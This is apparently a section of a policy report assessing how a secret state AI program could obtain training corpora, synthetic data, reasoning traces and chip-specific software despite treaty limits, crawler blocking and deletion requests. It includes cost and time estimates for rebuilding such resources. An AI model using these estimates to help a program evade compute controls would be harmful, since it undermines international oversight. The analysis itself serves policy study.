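Researchers who compare whole corpora mostly report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The scores below are all from 2024. Newer models do much better, but the gaps between corpora are still informative.

| Corpus | Source and size | Model and training tokens | MMLU score | Score with another corpus |
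|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 96 snapshots, filtered to 1.3 trillion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | 37 | 33 with FineWeb |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pool of 240 trillion tokens, filtered to 3.8 trillion | 7 billion parameters, 280 billion tokens | 50.8 | 37.3 with FineWeb-Edu |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 99 snapshots, filtered to 1.1 trillion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 59.0 | 53.4 with DCLM-Baseline |

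Li and colleagues built the DCLM-Baseline corpus, and their 240-trillion-token pool is Common Crawl's text from before 2023 with almost no filtering. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes Nvidia's corpus of the same name. In the paper's tests, only 73% of the training text came from the corpus under comparison, and the other 27% was the same for every model.

A better corpus can replace a good deal of computing power. A small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while the next-best public corpus needed about 300 billion tokens, or eight times as much computation, to match it. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, and it scored 64%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computation. The second comparison was not controlled, since Meta's model differed in more than its data. But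 if the factor of six is even roughly right, a program with few chips would gain about as much from choosing its text well as from having several times more chips.

The people who built each corpus in the table also ran the comparison, and their own corpus always came out ahead. Results can change with the set-up. In *SmolLM2* (2025), Hugging Face trained models on 350 billion tokens from each source and found FineWeb-Edu ahead of DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, the opposite of what Li and colleagues and Nvidia found. DCLM-Baseline did better on common-sense tests. The company then mixed the two, using 60% FineWeb-Edu, and got most of the benefits of both.

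The differences between corpora are large by the standards of the field. Nvidia's figures show a gap of about 7 points between the best and worst of three public corpora, averaged over ten tasks. That is more than the gain from the new model design tested in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which trains all 64 of its models on Nemotron-CC-HQ.

#### Newer releases

Much of what developers have added since 2024 is more text. FineWeb had grown beyond 18.5 trillion tokens by 2026, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). A sister corpus, FineWeb-2, has about 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes taking German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text from it. A secret program that wanted a model in its own language would therefore not have to start from raw web pages.

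*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports over 2.5 trillion new tokens for Nvidia's corpus. Most are model-rewritten text, and others come from three recent snapshots and from pages that a model translated into English from nine other languages. A language model also filtered the released version an extra time, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved test scores.

The Allen Institute's Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models, also reuses web data that others had selected. *Olmo 3* reports that the second stage, which raised the mathematics score sharply, used 100 billion tokens. About 22 billion of them came from a high-quality subset of Common Crawl and 5 billion from a crawl of science and technology pages. Both were outside datasets that the institute filtered or lightly changed.

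European developers who want to be independent also rely on these downloads. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a training plan that includes about 1.5 trillion tokens from Nvidia's web corpora. If projects that can recruit and spend openly would rather download web data than build their own corpora, a secret project presumably would too.

### Filtering is worth most to those with few chips

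Mohri and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the training data at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for as long as it helped. The smallest models never did as well when trained on the raw sample as on most of the filtered versions. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered one. The strictest filter left only about 2% of the text, so models trained on it ran out of new things to learn.

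The researchers also added pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the real text, and these did surprisingly little harm. The larger models even learned from them, presumably because related words still appeared together. This may matter for proposals to corrupt public datasets on purpose, although Mohri and colleagues caution that false text that looks exactly like good text could do real damage.

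Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering the full 240-trillion-token pool would stop helping at around 10^30 FLOP of training compute, 50,000 times what GPT-4 used. This forecast extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be off by a lot. But it would have to be too high by a factor of about a million to matter for a program near the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A program that small needs good filtering, which public corpora provide for free.

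A strict filter can also leave too little text for a long training run. Su and colleagues say that about 80% of DCLM-Baseline consists of near-copies, which leaves about 1 trillion tokens of distinct text. A 15-trillion-token run on that text alone would go through it 15 times, and earlier research found that repeats add less and less after about four passes. The full Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens from real pages, plus 1.9 trillion that a model rewrote. Nvidia used it for nearly half of a 15-trillion-token run with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its average lead across ten tasks was only half a point.

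### What small tests can't settle

None of the controlled comparisons used a model larger than 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data at several model sizes to check whether small tests predict the results of larger ones. Results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 412 million and 0.98 with those at 2.8 billion. The smallest test takes only 26 H100-hours, so even a team with little money can try filters. But 7 billion parameters is small, and Mohri and colleagues' results show that the best choice of data can change with scale.

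Benchmarks are an imperfect measure too. A classifier trained on questions and answers will select pages that resemble an exam, and models trained on those pages may do better on exams than in real use. In *Nemotron-CC*, part of the advantage comes from text that a model had rewritten as questions and answers. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 on MMLU when trained on all of Nvidia's high-quality text, but only 28.8, barely above guessing, when trained on just the real pages. The model trained on just the real pages did slightly better on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

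The test questions may also have been in the training text already. Li and colleagues removed every overlap with MMLU that they could find and trained again. The score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain their result. Nvidia did not clean its corpus in this way.

Nobody outside the leading companies can compare these corpora with the data those companies use. In 2024, the best 7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on public data scored 63.7 on MMLU. Qwen-2, a Chinese model of the same size trained on private data, scored 71.9, though some of that difference may come from longer training. Private collections could include licensed books, users' conversations and much better code, but nobody can tell from the public experiments how much those add.

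### Which parts would be hard to rebuild

The filtering recipe would be easy to replace. Hugging Face, Nvidia and the DataComp-LM team all publish their code, and others have used it successfully. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* used Hugging Face's tool to apply most of the FineWeb steps to one Common Crawl snapshot and got about 200 billion tokens. A team without the code could write its own from the papers. The costly part of the recipe was finding out what works, for which Hugging Face trained more than 70 models in about 80,000 H100-hours, or $160,000 at $2 an hour. A team that has read the results doesn't need to repeat that work.

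The labelled examples are not much harder to replace. If the 460,000 pages behind FineWeb-Edu averaged 1,200 tokens, as in the DataComp-LM pool, a model would have to process about 550 million tokens to score them. One server with eight H100s could probably do that in a day or two. Nvidia saw a licence problem with scores from Llama 3, so it made new labels with two other models. Classifiers trained on the new labels were each slightly worse than the original on average, but combining them with the DataComp-LM classifier gave better results than any of them alone. The scoring requires a competent model, and open-weights models are good enough.

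Old raw pages are hard to replace, because many have gone offline and a team that begins crawling today can't collect them. The news site SAN's article *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer online ten years later. Old snapshots also contain almost no text written by chatbots. DataComp-LM's pool ends before 2023, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A new crawl would pick up a lot of machine-written text, though whether that would make a model noticeably worse is an open question.

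### If a state ran its own crawl

A state could run its own web crawl. Penedo and colleagues say this takes significant resources and expertise, but OpenAI and Anthropic do it, and so do search engines. Russia has Yandex and China has Baidu, so their governments would not have to develop a crawler from scratch.

Common Crawl's figures give a rough estimate of how long it would take to crawl the web for a training corpus. The June crawl averages about 62 megabytes per second in compressed form, which a single one-gigabit connection could carry. If one crawl of that size yields about 200 billion tokens of usable English, 22 crawls would match the 4.4 trillion distinct tokens in Nemotron-CC. At 17 days each, they would take about a year, or five weeks with ten times the machines. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every crawl finds only new pages. In the June crawl, only 479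 million of the 2.10 billion page addresses, or 23%, were new to Common Crawl.

Copying an existing corpus is much quicker. The compressed DataComp-LM pool is 370 terabytes, which the same connection could download in about 34 days. A state that had to do its own crawling would therefore lose some time, but the missing pages would probably matter more. Its collection would lack pages that had been deleted or that website owners had closed to crawlers.

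### How websites close their pages

Most site owners who want to keep crawlers out list them in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains that supply three well-known corpora, including C4. They estimated that within a single year, robots.txt restrictions had come to cover about 5% of C4's tokens, and 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. They also estimated that sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

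More news sites have begun blocking crawlers since then. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American sites now block at least one crawler that collects training text. In a similar count in February 2024, 61 of 106 sites (58%) did. Only nine of the 50 biggest sites still allow Common Crawl's crawler.

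Network companies can refuse a crawler's requests, which robots.txt can't do. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites since July 2025. In July 2026 it announced stricter defaults, starting on 15 September, that would allow crawling for search but block crawling for AI training on pages with adverts. Digiday's *Media Briefing* on the announcement describes a much larger grey market of crawlers that don't identify themselves. An earlier briefing cites an analyst who counted 21 companies that sell text from publishers' sites and more than 70 that buy it.

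On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised publishers a single setting that would keep their pages out of AI training. According to The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping*, the setting applies only to future training, and crawling stays allowed unless a publisher changes it. Microsoft will adopt the setting in February 2027 and Google later that year.

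A secret program would already be breaking an international agreement, so it would have no reason to respect a website's opt-out setting. Such restrictions affect it mainly by limiting what Common Crawl collects. Common Crawl publishes a list of sites that have opted out, which includes the BBC, Reuters and, in one entry from an American trade body, more than 900 news sites. If Common Crawl stays away from those sites, it won't supply their new pages. A state could try to collect the pages itself, but Cloudflare and others might block its crawler.

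It is hard to say how much the missing pages would matter. News sites are a small part of the web, but the best filters keep only 1% or 2% of a raw crawl, and well-edited articles probably make up a larger share of the pages they keep.

### Why old copies can't be recalled

Publishers have also asked Common Crawl to delete articles it has already collected. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported Alex Reisner's finding that the archive contained millions of paywalled articles and that leading AI companies had trained on them. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarizes his investigation.

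Many New York Times articles were still in Common Crawl's archive more than two years after the newspaper asked for their removal in July 2023. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that a Times spokesperson told another outlet in late 2023 that Common Crawl had complied. After learning of Reisner's findings, the spokesperson said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the articles. Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, denied that the organization had lied to publishers. He has also said that it starts removing material promptly, that nobody there ever claimed the process was instant or complete, and that its crawler does not go behind paywalls.

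Publishers put more pressure on Common Crawl in 2026. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that in April the News/Media Alliance sent Common Crawl a letter concerning 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, that had opted out and wanted their articles removed. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reports that the group's lawyers accuse Common Crawl of confirming some removals and later saying that technical costs had prevented them. Common Crawl would not comment on the letter.

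Even a complete deletion would remove text only from Common Crawl's own archive. FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC are separate datasets with text from the same pages, and anyone who downloaded them still has that text. Common Crawl has had trouble deleting one newspaper's articles from an archive it controls, and, as with PyTorch, nobody could recall every downloaded copy.

Publishers are also restricting access to other archives. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) found that most of the American news sites now restricting the Wayback Machine, which saves old versions of web pages, are local papers. They fear that AI companies will take their articles from it, though no publisher has confirmed a case. The Wayback Machine already limits bulk downloads, so it was never as convenient a source as Common Crawl. The publishers' restrictions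 will make it harder for historians, as much as for anyone training a model, to recover news pages that later disappear.

A collection frozen today would lose its usefulness slowly for many purposes. Li and colleagues and Nvidia both got higher MMLU scores from DCLM-Baseline, which has no pages from after 2022, than from FineWeb-Edu, which has pages up to 2024. Filtering mattered more than recency on that exam, which has few questions about recent events. A model trained on the frozen text would still lack information about later software, research or politics, but a program could fill some of those gaps with a small crawl of its own.

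### Training on openly licensed text alone

One experiment gives an idea of what would remain if copyrighted web text were unavailable. In 2025 a group including the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including government documents, old books, scientific papers and code. The group trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one with 1 trillion tokens and the other with 2 trillion, and reported that they performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size.

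Those Llama models date from 2023 and were well behind newer models by the time of the experiment. In Li and colleagues' comparison, Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 45.8 on MMLU, 18 points below their own model, trained on 2.6 trillion. Better filtering and added mathematics and code account for some of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the copyrighted pages. But publishers and open-source developers have licensed this text for anyone to copy, so even if a campaign against web crawling succeeded, a secret program would still have enough text to train a usable small model.

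## Experiments on open synthetic data and reasoning examples

A team can also use a model to write some of its training text, known as synthetic data. Developers use models to tidy up web pages, turn facts into practice questions and write worked solutions for training. The published synthetic datasets fall into four main kinds.

| Kind | How developers make it | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web text | A model rephrases an existing page in a new format | "Who was Paul Revere Williams?", followed by a short answer about his career as an architect |
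| Generated textbooks | A model writes about a topic from what it learned in training | "Why ice floats. Most liquids shrink when they freeze, but water expands by about 9%, so ice is lighter than the water around it." |
| Reasoning traces | A stronger model solves a problem, and the dataset keeps its working | How many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? "33 plus 20 is 53, but that counts the 6 multiples of 15 twice. So 47. Check with 1 to 15: 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Correct." |
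| Tasks with automatic checkers | A person or model sets a task and writes a program that scores the result | "List the files in this folder that contain the word ERROR, in alphabetical order." A test compares the list with the right one. |

The first example is shortened from FinePhrase, a dataset that Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) present in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* The other three are made up.

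### Rewriting web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from C4, for instance as questions and answers. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal parts of original and rewritten text. When the original text came from 85 billion tokens of web pages, the model trained on the mixture averaged 49.4% across eight general tests, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the original pages alone. Doubling the number of original pages didn't raise the score (47.3%). They estimate that the rewriting made pretraining about three times faster.

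Maini and colleagues conclude that rewritten text can't give a model new knowledge and only helps it learn faster. Their largest gain fits this conclusion less well. It was on a test of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 34% to 44% with rewritten text alone. They suspect that the rewriting model corrected errors, in which case this gain came from that model's own training and not from the original pages.

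Nvidia used the method on a much larger scale for the rewritten part of Nemotron-CC. Niklaus and colleagues tested the prompts used for its high-quality portion one at a time. For each prompt, they trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and compared the results with DCLM-Baseline, the best ordinary web corpus in their tests.

| Training text | Average score on 12 tests |
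|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, with no rewriting | 13.8 |
| Nvidia's question-and-answer prompt | 14.6 |
| Nvidia's other four prompts | 11.8 to 13.2 |
| New prompt: tables | 14.8 |
| New prompt: maths problems | 15.3 |
| Tables, with the best rewriting model | 17.2 |

The scores are low because the models were small and were trained on little text, so only the differences between them matter. Runs with different random seeds typically varied by less than half a point. Only one of Nvidia's five prompts produced text that clearly beat good web text, which suggests that a poorly chosen prompt can waste the effort of rewriting.

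A bigger rewriting model didn't help much. Google's Gemma 3 produced slightly better training text with 1 billion parameters than with 27 billion. The best rewriter was Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, although it often failed to follow its instructions (the question about the architect was supposed to be a maths problem). SmolLM2 got only 57% of its equations right, compared with 79% for Qwen 3, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But 76% of Qwen 3's outputs began with the same word, and Niklaus and colleagues think the greater variety of SmolLM2's text made up for its mistakes.

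Most of the gain seems to come from the new format rather than from knowledge passed down by the rewriting model, since larger rewriting models did no better. Some of the gain may be because the new format resembles the tests. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the score on a test of everyday common sense. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gain, since the rewritten text overlapped with the tests slightly less than the original pages did.

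The largest models in these comparisons come from *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by DatologyAI, which sells data preparation and so has an interest in the result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the company's rewritten text scored 63.7%, compared with 61.1% for Nvidia's rewritten text and 56.6% for lightly filtered web pages. The company chose its own source pages, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of its rewriting method.

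The company also tested whether a model can make up for a shortage of web text. Training twice on only 10 billion tokens gave a score of 45.5%. Having Meta's Llama write continuations of the text raised this to 46.2%, the same as with 20 billion tokens of real pages. But Llama was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so its continuations could include facts missing from the original 10 billion.

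### Text written from scratch

Hugging Face's Cosmopedia contains 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a model called Mixtral. *BeyondWeb* compared it with plain summaries of web pages written by an 8-billion-parameter model. Training with the summaries gave a score of 46.7%, nearly as good as the 47.1% with Cosmopedia, while repeating the web text gave 45.5%. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from packing information more tightly rather than from passing on the larger model's knowledge, although two datasets can reach similar scores for different reasons.

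Tests of a newer dataset, SYNTH, have produced conflicting results. The French company Pleias generated SYNTH's 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, using helper models it had trained on a frontier model's output. In *It's All Training* (2026), the company reports training three 600-million-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. The SYNTH model beat the other two, which were trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. But in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below the 13.8 for DCLM-Baseline.

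The different tests probably account for much of this. SYNTH includes instructions and multiple-choice questions, so its model was trained on the test format throughout. Pleias briefly trained the other two models on the format, but they still did no better than guessing on MMLU. Niklaus and colleagues instead measured which answer a model assigned the highest probability, which depends less on training in the format. Pleias also reports that its models did poorly on questions about broad web knowledge. SYNTH looks useful for training a small model to recall particular facts, but not as a replacement for a web corpus.

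### Reasoning traces

*OpenThoughts*, by Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough public study of reasoning traces. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each one, they made 31,600 examples using one method, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science.

| Choice | Better option | Worse option |
|---|---|---|
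| Source of the code questions | Best of 27 sources: 38.8 | Worst source: 21.6 |
| Number of code sources | Two: 41.3 | Sixteen: 36.4 |
| Teacher for the maths answers | Alibaba's QwQ-32B: 44.2 | Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus: 30.6 |
| Removing maths answers that a model judged wrong | Removing answers at random: 41.6 | Removing the ones judged wrong: 40.0 |

The student model was the same throughout, so these differences come from the data. Training on QwQ-32B's examples also gave better results than training on DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself does better on several of the tests. Trained on the final dataset of 1.2 million examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school maths competition. A similar model that DeepSeek had trained on its own examples scored 38%.

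Two other projects from 2025 seemed to show that a thousand examples are enough to improve a model's reasoning substantially. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and made it reason for longer. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from about 27% to 57%. *LIMO*, by Ye and colleagues, reported a similar score with 817 examples.

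Ye and colleagues argue that the model had learned the maths in pretraining and that the few examples only taught it to use that knowledge in long solutions. When they trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, it scored only about 10%. Most of the ability shown in these two results was therefore already in the base model.

Guha and colleagues found that the same student model scored higher when trained on their larger set of examples than on either small set. But test scores don't show whether the student gained new abilities or used its old ones more reliably. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, so nobody outside the company knows how many similar problems it contains. If a secret program pretrained its own model on public web text, that model might improve much less from the same examples.

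### Does training on model output ruin a model?

In a widely cited 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model, had it write the training text for the next one, and repeated this several times. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and after several rounds the models produced repetitive nonsense, a decline researchers call model collapse.

Rare facts disappear first, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency correctly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a new model trained only on those pages learns nothing about the disease and can't pass that knowledge on to later models.

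Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding to a 2023 preprint of this work, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. Their paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), compares replacing the old data in each round with adding the new data to it. They worked out the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E is the error after the first round, the error after n rounds is

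replacing: n × E

adding: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

When developers add data, round n contributes only 1/n of the total, and because the error is squared, its noise counts for 1/n².

| Rounds | Error when replacing | Error when adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | E |
| 10 | 10 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100 E | 1.63 E |

The second error never exceeds 1.65 times E, no matter how many rounds follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in small language models, which got steadily worse when synthetic text replaced the original text and stayed about as good when synthetic text was added to it. The two papers are compatible, since Shumailov and colleagues also found a much milder decline when they kept a tenth of the original text.

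Later work has mostly refined this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that replacement leads to collapse in another simple statistical model and says that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues had collected. The strictest counts any increase in error over training on real data alone as collapse, so a model can meet that definition and still be useful.

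Real data may also become a smaller share of what developers can collect. *ForTIFAI* (2025) models this by adding real and synthetic text in every round, while the real share falls from 100% to 15% over six rounds. It counts the rounds before performance drops below a set level.

A secret program could avoid the worst case by keeping its copy of an old web corpus. Niklaus and colleagues tried mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text. All beat DCLM-Baseline, and the best contained 60% to 80%. Each of the four new prompts did worse without original pages, by 2 points for tutorials but only 0.1 for maths problems. These tests cover a single round of rewriting, so they can't rule out slower damage over many rounds. A program that took all its text from one generator would also run more risk. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained on a few synthetic sources are more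 fragile than those trained on many.

### Tasks with automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker doesn't require a stronger model to copy, so a secret program could in principle use it to train a model that outperforms the best teacher model it can download.

Good tasks take a lot of work to make, however. A task for an agent that uses a computer needs clear instructions, a simulated machine in the right starting state, and a test of the final state. *Endless Terminals* (2026) says that existing collections of command-line tasks contain at most hundreds, because making them by hand is expensive. Its software has a model write the tasks, starting states and tests, and keeps only the tasks that a capable model can sometimes solve. This removes broken tasks, but also any that are too hard for that model.

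According to its developers, *SETA* (2026) is the largest open collection of command-line tasks in 2026, with more than 4,500. A training run that used 512 tasks per round would get through all of them in nine rounds. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) extend the idea to web browsing in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. They have models build working copies of websites, where an agent can practise without doing harm and a program can check what it did.

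*AutoGym* (2026) argues that these environments, not the learning algorithms, now limit progress. It warns that tasks a model writes in one go often only look difficult. The people making this argument build environments themselves, but Scher independently named good environments as data worth keeping from spreading.

The gains from this kind of training can also come mostly from the base model. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model separately with correct scores and with random ones. Its result on a standard maths test rose by about 29 points with the correct scores and by about 21 with the random ones, which contain no information about maths. Random scores did little for models from other families. A public task set tested only on Qwen may therefore look more valuable than it is.

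AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write tasks and grade answers, and they keep most of the results private. Models may be able to replace these experts for problems with a definite answer. In *OpenThoughts*, models trained on the best model-written maths questions scored 58.8 on average in maths, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written questions. It is much less clear whether models could replace experts in judging a legal argument or a month-long engineering project. No simple program can score the result of such tasks, so any shortage of expert data is probably in areas like these.

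### What a program could make for itself

With an open-weights model and an inference engine, a secret program could produce much of this data itself. Niklaus and colleagues compare the resources used to generate several public datasets. The last column assumes $2 per GPU-hour.

| Dataset | Tokens | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 80 billion | 4,000 | $8,000 |
| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over $20,000 |
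| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 14,700 | $29,400 |
| REWIRE, rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter model | 400 billion | 352,000 | $704,000 |

Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow at an unmonitored site, could generate a dataset like FinePhrase in about 38 days. Other teams already make such datasets. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of a German model used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of mediocre German text. Models trained on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better original pages.

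Reasoning traces also take little compute to generate. If the 1.2 million examples in the OpenThoughts dataset average 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, they contain 12 billion tokens. One server with eight H100s would generate them in 11 days at the theoretical limit of 13,000 tokens per second calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model. It would take longer in practice, because long answers fill up the key-value cache.

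The published datasets save a program more in experiments than in computing time. Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens to find out which prompts work, and Guha and colleagues ran a thousand experiments to choose questions and teacher models. But the papers report the results, so a team that had read them could make similar data without the datasets.

As with the web corpora, removing the published datasets would achieve little. Stopping the spread of AI algorithms and data, one of the 28 measures Scher considers, could still work for new releases. Companies could also hide the reasoning of their newer models or stop releasing weights. A program would then have to keep using older models as teachers. This would barely affect its rewritten web text, because a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters is enough for that, but its reasoning traces would fall behind those of developers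 with access to newer models. To catch up, it would need reinforcement learning on tasks harder than its old models could write or solve, and it would have to build most of those tasks itself.

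## Software tied to the chip, and how fast an old copy ages

A dataset is equally useful on any chip, but some training software works only on one company's chips, and sometimes only on one generation of them. If a secret program switched to another company's chips, or ran old software on newer chips, some of the software it had downloaded could therefore stop working.

### The layers below the framework

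When an engineer multiplies two matrices in PyTorch, the framework calls a maths library, which selects a suitable kernel from the many it contains. A compiler has already turned that kernel's source code into instructions for the chip. The driver loads these instructions onto the chip, sets aside memory and starts the work. If several chips share the matrices, a communication library moves the partial results between the chips and adds them up.

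| Layer | Nvidia's version | Is the source code public? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Nvidia GPU driver | Only the part that runs inside the Linux kernel |
| Compiler | Compilers in the CUDA toolkit | Mostly not |
| Maths libraries | cuBLAS for matrices, cuDNN for neural networks | Mostly not |
| Communication library | NCCL | Yes |
| Additional kernels | FlashAttention and others, often from outside Nvidia | Mostly |

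CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Anyone can download it for free, but the licence restricts how they may use it. Nvidia (2020) forbade users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the development kit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports a later clause, in the licence installed with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, that forbids users to take apart programs made with the kit in order to translate them for other companies' chips. The clause seems to target translation layers, which convert a finished Nvidia program so that it runs on another chip. It doesn't stop programmers from rewriting their own source code for a different chip. Its main effect on a secret AI program may be to discourage chipmakers from openly selling a translation layer that the AI program could use.

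AMD publishes the source code for most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. ROCm's communication library began as a modified copy of NCCL. Google publishes the XLA compiler but supplies the last layer for its TPU chips only in compiled form, without source code. Google mostly rents out TPUs in its own data centres, so a hidden project would have trouble getting any.

Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which connects frameworks to the company's Ascend AI chips. Xinhua's *Huawei open-sources chip software ecosystem* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Huawei had announced the full release of CANN's source code. Huawei's *CHANGELOG* (2026) describes version 8.5.0, from January 2026, as fully open source for two series of Ascend hardware. CANN is now more open than CUDA, at least by Huawei's description.

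### How FlashAttention saves time

FlashAttention, a set of open kernels, is the best example of software that depends on the chip, because its developers have rewritten it for each new chip generation and published the speeds. It computes attention, the step in which each token draws on the keys and values of earlier ones. The chip uses the keys to score how relevant each earlier token is, turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, and uses the weights to average the values.

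For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head in each layer computes a grid of 67 million scores, which takes up 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. An A100 has only about 20 MB of the fast on-chip memory that kernels work in, split into 108 pieces. A simple kernel therefore writes the grid to the main memory, which is about ten times slower, and reads it back for the next step.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids writing the scores to main memory by using a technique called tiling. The kernel loads a small block of keys and values into the fast memory, does all the work on that block and moves on to the next. This is difficult because the weights have to add up to 1, so each weight depends on all the scores, including those in blocks the kernel hasn't reached yet.

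The solution is to keep running totals and divide at the end. Suppose a token has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 4, the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the weights are proportional to powers of 2. The kernel processes two scores at a time:

| Block | Sum of the powers | Powers times values |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 and 3 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 × 10 + 8 × 20 = 180 |
| Scores 2 and 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4 × 30 + 16 × 40 = 760 |
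| Total | 30 | 940 |

The answer is 940/30, or about 31.3, exactly what the kernel would get by processing all four scores together. A real kernel also subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the powers from growing too large, and adjusts the totals when it finds a larger one.

On an A100, tiling cut the memory traffic for a small GPT-2 model's attention from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and its running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The amount of arithmetic rose by 13%, because the kernel recalculates the scores for the backward pass instead of storing them.

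### Three versions on three generations of chips

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) divided the work better among the A100's processing units and reached up to 73% of the chip's rated speed. The H100 replaced the A100, and the B200 followed. The next table shows the best published 16-bit results for each version on each chip.

| Version | A100, rated at 312 trillion operations per second | H100, rated at 989 trillion | B200, rated at 2,250 trillion |
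|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | 73% | 35% | Runs, but slower than version 4 on longer texts |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Not designed for it | 75% | Does not run |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Not designed for it | Runs | 71% |

The H100 figures come from *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), and the B200 figures from *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026). Version 2 of FlashAttention runs at about 230 trillion operations per second on an A100 and about 350 trillion on an H100. It is only about 50% faster on the H100, although that chip is rated more than three times as fast as the A100.

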